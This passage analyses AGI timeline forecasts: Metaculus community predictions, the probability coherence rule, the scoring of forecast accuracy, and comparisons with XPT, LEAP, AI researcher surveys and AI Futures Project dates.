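The closest thing to a proper test was a bet between Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. This is some evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, since he gave the result at least twice the probability Christiano did. But both had thought it unlikely, and Christiano had said in advance that the result would be mostly noise.

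### What a coherent forecaster can expect

The dispute involves a rule of probability that a forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who says 20% now but expects, on average, to say 30% next month already has reason to say 30%.

The rule is about the average, so a forecaster can still know in advance which direction is more likely. A forecaster at 80% might see a nine-in-ten chance of being at 82% next week and a one-in-ten chance of being at 62%. The forecast will probably rise, but the average is still 80%. Yudkowsky was wrong if he meant that a good forecaster's probabilities are as likely to go up as down.

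The rule does limit how far a forecaster can expect to move. Writing in May 2023 about fears of AI catastrophe, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that nobody should be more than 50% sure that one of their probabilities will later double. Otherwise the average of the probabilities they might later hold would be above today's figure, even if the probability fell to zero in every other case. He also thought that people should generally expect to move towards whatever they now think likely, so someone who considers an event improbable but keeps becoming more worried about it should be suspicious of their own reasoning.

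In February 2021 the community put the chance of a weak system before 2029 at 25%, and by spring 2023 it had raised that to 50% or more. A coherent forecaster in 2021 could have put the chance of such a rise as high as one in two. The revision was large, but it doesn't by itself show that anybody had been reasoning badly, and newcomers may have caused part of it.

The rule applies to probabilities, so it doesn't apply directly to a median date. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it is still absent after n years is 0.97ⁿ, which first drops below one half in year 23. If AGI doesn't arrive in the first year, the median is then still 23 years away, so it has moved one year later. The forecaster could predict this without having made a mistake, because the small chance that AGI arrives during the year balances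 the shift.

Now suppose that news raises the yearly chance to 6%. AGI becomes more likely than not to have arrived by year 12, so the median moves 11 years earlier, and the chance of AGI within five years rises from 14% to 27%. The weak question shifted by roughly this much in early 2022, when the expected wait fell from about 20 years to 11. A forecaster could move the median ten years earlier by going from thinking AGI very unlikely in the next five years to thinking it fairly unlikely, which is a smaller change of view than "ten years sooner" suggests.

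A better test of Yudkowsky's charge would be to choose a fixed year, track the community's probability that AGI will arrive by then, and repeat this on many questions. If the probabilities kept rising on average, forecasters would be reacting too slowly.

Recent evidence suggests that forecasters elsewhere also reacted slowly. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked 18 months of forecasts by AI researchers, elite forecasters, the public and Todd himself, and found that most had expected slower progress than occurred. In August 2025, Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more bullish than most forecasts. AI had reached 94% by September. Todd thought that many of his early forecasts were too slow because he had chosen a rate midway between the older trend and the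 recent, faster one, and that he had corrected this by the end of 2025. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effects on GDP or employment yet.

This supports Yudkowsky's general complaint better than the weak question does. While AI was beating forecasts on benchmarks, the weak question's forecast date drifted later until the summer of 2026.

### The gap to superintelligence

Another way to look for mistakes is to compare Metaculus questions with one another. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked how long it would take to get from the weak system to the first superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people. Presumably such an AI could do whatever the strong question requires. If so, it can't arrive before the strong system does, so the gap from weak AGI to superintelligence should be at least as long as the one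 from weak to strong AGI.

The published medians don't match that. On 30 October 2025, the page for Anthony's weak question showed a weak date of October 2027 and a strong date of June 2033, 68 months apart, but the forecast gap to superintelligence was 32.8 months. Christopher King had noted the same mismatch under Leong's post in March 2023, when the forecast gap was 42.6 months and the two dates were more than five and a half years apart.

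Teerth Aloke replied that the criteria differ. King answered that they still imply the ordering, and he is probably right about raw ability. But the strong question requires someone to demonstrate, or credibly vouch for, a system that can build a model Ferrari, and the owners of a superintelligent AI might prioritize other uses for it.

A more important reply is that the gap between the median dates of two events can differ from the median time between them. For example, development might have two consecutive stages, each with an independent 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median length of each stage is one year. There is only a 36% chance that both stages take one year, so the median time to finish both is 11 years. The median finishing dates of the two stages are therefore ten years apart, although the median length of the second stage is one year.

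The Metaculus forecasts have the long tails that produce this effect. In October 2025 the upper quartile for the gap was 135 months, and in July users had given a 12% chance that it would exceed 600 months, or 50 years. A rough calculation from the October quartiles, treating the wait for the weak system and the gap after it as independent, puts the median date for superintelligence at about the middle of 2033. That is almost exactly the strong date, so the forecasts are only just consistent. But independence is a generous assumption, because someone who expects slow progress up to weak AGI will usually expect slow progress afterwards too. If the two waits are perfectly correlated, the medians do add, and the median date for superintelligence is July 2030, three years before the strong system. The correct date is probably somewhere in between, which would leave a real inconsistency, but one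 much smaller than the raw figures suggest.

The inconsistency may also not exist in any individual's forecasts. Only 332 people had forecast the gap, compared with about 1,800 on the strong question, and the site does not require the two groups' forecasts to be consistent.

By 26 October 2026 most of the mismatch had gone. Metaculus then put the weak and strong dates 38 months apart and forecast a gap of 28.1 months to superintelligence. The gap forecast had shortened by less than five months in a year, and nearly all the change came from the strong date, which had become about two and a half years earlier.

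## How accurate Metaculus has been on AI, and how its dates compare with other forecasts

Neither AGI question has an answer yet, so nobody can score the forecasts. The closest evidence of their accuracy is Metaculus's record on other AI questions, which three studies examined between 2021 and 2023.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

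The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to dates and quantities. It treats a forecast of a date as a long series of yes-or-no forecasts ("by 2030?", "by 2031?" and so on) and averages their Brier scores across the question's range:

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{o ≤ x})² dx

Here x runs from 0 at the start of the range to 1 at the end, and F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is no later than x. The term 1{o ≤ x} is 1 if the actual outcome o is no later than x, and 0 otherwise.

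Suppose a question covers 20 years, a forecaster is certain an event will happen in 2030, and it happens in 2034. The forecast's error is 1, the maximum, for four years, which is a fifth of the range, so the CRPS is 1² × 0.2 = 0.2. If the forecaster had given 2030 and 2034 a 50% chance each, the error over those four years would have been 0.5, and the CRPS would have been 0.5² × 0.2 = 0.05.

### Three studies of the record

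In July 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, examined 259 AI questions on Metaculus. He used the community forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. For the 41 resolved questions about whether a development would occur by a deadline, the forecasts implied that about 17.5 developments would happen, and 11 did.

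If the probabilities had been right and the questions independent, there would have been only a 2.5% chance of a result that low. The true chance was higher because AI developments tend to arrive together. The chance also rose to 25% when Dillon used the probabilities of a forecaster more cautious than three-quarters of the crowd. He concluded there was weak evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon.

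Dillon recognised a selection effect in the date questions, which seemed to show the opposite because six of the seven that had resolved did so earlier than expected. If a site asks about 41 events spread over many years and someone checks soon afterwards, only the early events will have resolved, so the forecasters' dates will seem too late even if they judged the whole set perfectly. He therefore counted the unresolved questions too. Forecasters had given five events at least a 75% chance of happening by the time he checked, but only two had happened, or three on a generous reading.

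Forecasters were much too confident on 16 questions about quantities. Only two answers landed in the middle half of the forecast range, where about eight should have. The errors fell equally in both directions.

In 2023, Metaculus published its own study, by Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred, in reply to a charge that its yes-or-no forecasts on AI were "near chance". The charge was based on a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.237 for a subset of questions. Across all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, the community scored 0.207. On 88 questions about dates and quantities, its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is also better, was 0.096. A forecast that spread probability evenly over the range scored 0.172, and one that named a single value with certainty and missed by a tenth of the range would score 0.1.

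The study argued that even a perfect judge of probabilities scores badly on uncertain questions. If events that deserve a 40% chance happen 40% of the time, a forecaster who says 40% averages a Brier score of 0.24. In a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, the community still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

That is better evidence that the forecasters were honest about their uncertainty than that they were knowledgeable. Always saying 50% is also an easy baseline to beat. Since 11 of Dillon's 41 developments happened, anyone who had said 27% every time would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the 0.203 he found for the community. Nobody knew that rate in advance, but a forecaster who generally doubted that things would happen by a deadline would have come close. The CRPS result is stronger evidence of skill. When the researchers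 resampled the questions, the community did as badly as the baseline in fewer than one in a thousand resamples.

Metaculus's scores also average over the whole time a question is open, including the final weeks, when the answer may be nearly known. In one snapshot of the site's public track record, the community's Brier score on AI questions was 0.198 when they resolved but 0.254 a year earlier, no better than always forecasting 50%. Only 13 questions had been open that long, so the year-ahead score justifies some caution but not a firm conclusion.

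Neither study provides much evidence on whether forecasters expect too much or too little of AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) looked for such a bias. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned the tournament's questions in 2019, and the tournament offered prize money for accurate forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers.

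Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out across all the questions combined. Prieto warned that some of the measures had little to do with AI. One was based on a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations. The number of papers over a few months may also depend on conference deadlines.

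About 70% of the forecasts scored better than an even spread of probability. Their average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's questions about dates and quantities. Higher scores are better, and an even spread scores zero. The comparison is a little unfair, because many tournament questions closed more than a year before anybody knew the answer. The scores are for the Metaculus Prediction, which weights forecasters by skill, so the community's own scores may differ.

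Dillon and Prieto seem to disagree about the direction of forecasters' errors because they mostly measured different things. Dillon used yes-or-no questions about whether a named development would happen in time, while Prieto used questions about how high benchmark scores would go. Forecasters can overestimate how many developments will happen in time while underestimating how much scores will improve. Some of the misses Dillon found occurred because nobody had attempted the task, or because a result met the technical standard but its authors had not submitted it to a journal, which the question required.

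### Why the record says little about AGI dates

Half of Dillon's yes-or-no questions lasted 77 days or less. Prieto found no loss of accuracy between horizons of under a year and about two years, but forecasts on the strong question have usually been for dates much further away. The questions in Metaculus's study also covered different subjects (company funding, export bans, AI legislation and the popularity of research fields), and someone can forecast all of these well without knowing when a machine will pass a two-hour Turing test. Metaculus acknowledged that a good record across such questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

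Forecasters also have little to gain from working hard on a question that may stay open for decades. Those who care about their rank on the site would do better to work on questions that resolve this year, and a higher rank may not matter much to them if AGI does arrive.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to solve this problem in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to Hadshar, the tournament used "reciprocal scoring" for long-run questions, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. Forecasts can then be scored before the event happens, but the scores are a good measure of accuracy only if the other group's consensus is accurate.

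### The median that passed

The AGI forecasts themselves have had one partial test. In spring 2023 the community gave even odds that the weak system would arrive by January 2026, and the question was still open in October 2026. This alone is hardly a failure, since a good forecaster's medians should be too early about half the time. As a yes-or-no forecast, 50% by January 2026 gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the system arrived by then. In January 2025 the median was December 2026, which will also prove too early unless somebody announces a qualifying system within weeks. A second miss would add only a little evidence, because the same obstacle could explain both.

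The forecasters may have expected AI to improve faster than it did, or AI may have been good enough but nobody ran all four tests on one system. The second explanation fits the autumn of 2026, when models were already solving research mathematics, better than January, when the best model might still have failed the game or the Turing test.

Either way, the forecast was too early for this question, which requires a public announcement. Laboratories put their effort into coding agents and reasoning models rather than systems that both talked and played Atari games, although after Gato it was reasonable to expect more such systems. The error is evidence that the community misjudged what laboratories would choose to demonstrate, but only weak evidence that it misjudged how fast AI would improve.

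Todd's October 2026 review makes it look even less likely that forecasters are generally over-optimistic about AI. Over the previous 18 months, superforecasters (people with excellent records, mainly on short-range political and economic questions) and the public had underestimated progress most. AI researchers had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast, but AI had reached 53% a year before the deadline. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

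The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

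Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found smaller errors over a shorter period. Median forecasts for most benchmarks in 2025 were close, although the one for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was about 20 points too low. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected it later. A good forecast of next year's benchmarks is therefore little evidence of a good AGI date, which matters when interpreting Todd's results. Two people can expect the same scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if one thinks benchmarks measure what matters and the other doesn't. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, who has argued AGI is several decades away.

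### Other forecasts of AGI

Four other groups have published dates that people often compare with Metaculus's. Hadshar reported the forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute surveys regularly. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts in October 2023. Lifland and colleagues updated the AI Futures Project's forecasts in November 2026.

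| Forecast | When made | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus weak question | October 2026 | One system that can pass four tests, including an Atari game | September 2027 |
| Metaculus strong question | December 2026 | One system that can pass four harder tests, including building a model car | April 2030 |
| XPT (Hadshar) | October 2022 | One system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, expert questions, programming problems and the Atari game | Superforecasters 2060, experts 2046 |
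| LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
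| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The XPT is the clearest comparison because its question uses most of the strong Metaculus question's tests but replaces the model car with the weak question's Atari game. The system it describes is therefore harder to build than the weak question's and easier to build than the strong question's. When the XPT forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, the Metaculus dates were 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the strong one. If the two groups had agreed about AI, the XPT date would have fallen between those years. The XPT superforecasters gave 2060, at least 20 years later than the difference in definitions can explain, and put the chance of arrival before 2035 at only about 5%.

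The XPT experts' date of 2046 was closer, but only nine of them specialised in AI. The superforecasters' answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 when it was defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound economic transformation. They evidently thought a machine could pass all four tests and still leave most people in work.

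In LEAP's forecasts, the effect of the definition is harder to separate from expectations about progress. For office work, LEAP sets a much higher standard than the strong question, because a system has to beat very good professionals across whole occupations. But unlike the strong question, LEAP doesn't require a robot. Forecasters also had to predict when more than half the panel would agree that AGI existed, which might take longer than building it.

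The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that this agreement comes before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional forecast has to reach 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between its median of 2050 and its upper quartile of 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. Metaculus's strong date in June 2026, just after the panel answered, was February 2033.

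A tougher definition could account for much of that 24-year gap, but probably not all. The panel also forecast the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that AI could complete with 80% reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research group METR added a model that could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Experts who underestimate progress over eight months may also underestimate it over 25 years, although Epoch AI's results give reason not to assume so.

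The dates in the researcher survey depend heavily on how the question is worded. Besides "high-level machine intelligence", the standard in the table, the survey asked about "full automation of labor", which AI Impacts defines as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported the dates as 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second, although a machine that could do every task should also be able to do every job. That 69-year gap is wider than any between Metaculus and the other medians in the table, so the difference between Metaculus's 2030 and the survey's 2047 is a poor measure of how far researchers and Metaculus users disagree.

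The survey dates also become outdated. AI Impacts questioned researchers again in late 2024, but the results came out only in autumn 2026, when Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covered the researchers' fears of human extinction or loss of power. Respondents expected AI to solve a major mathematical problem in about 2054, but it had apparently done so by the time the results came out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April, still used the 2023 survey's date of 2047.

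Changes over time are easier to compare than the dates themselves, as long as each group's definition stays the same. The researchers' date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) compares the surveys with Metaculus's date for strong AGI, which moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. Because researchers in a separate survey also moved their date earlier, new forecasters on Metaculus and its weighting of recent forecasts are unlikely to explain all of the shift there.

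The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects faster progress than Metaculus does. In October 2026 the Metaculus community gave slightly better than even odds that a system able to pass a school mathematics exam and learn an Atari game would be announced before 2028. Lifland and colleagues give similar odds, 35–65%, to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything by then. Some of the difference may arise because the weak question requires a public demonstration, but most of it must be disagreement about progress, because Lifland and colleagues give about as early a date for a far more demanding definition.

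Their argument depends on AI automating AI research. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, they expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They calculated from METR's estimates that progress at Anthropic was already 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Several simple extrapolations of recent trends put the superhuman researcher's arrival between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

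These extrapolations are not independent, since they all assume that a recent speed-up will continue, and some rely on employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them. The group's dates have also moved quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 likely. Less than three months before the November update, the chance of a speed-up as large as the one the group now infers was under 4% even in his version of its model, the most aggressive one. The group was right to revise its dates after such a surprise, but the surprise is also a reason to trust the model's next date less.
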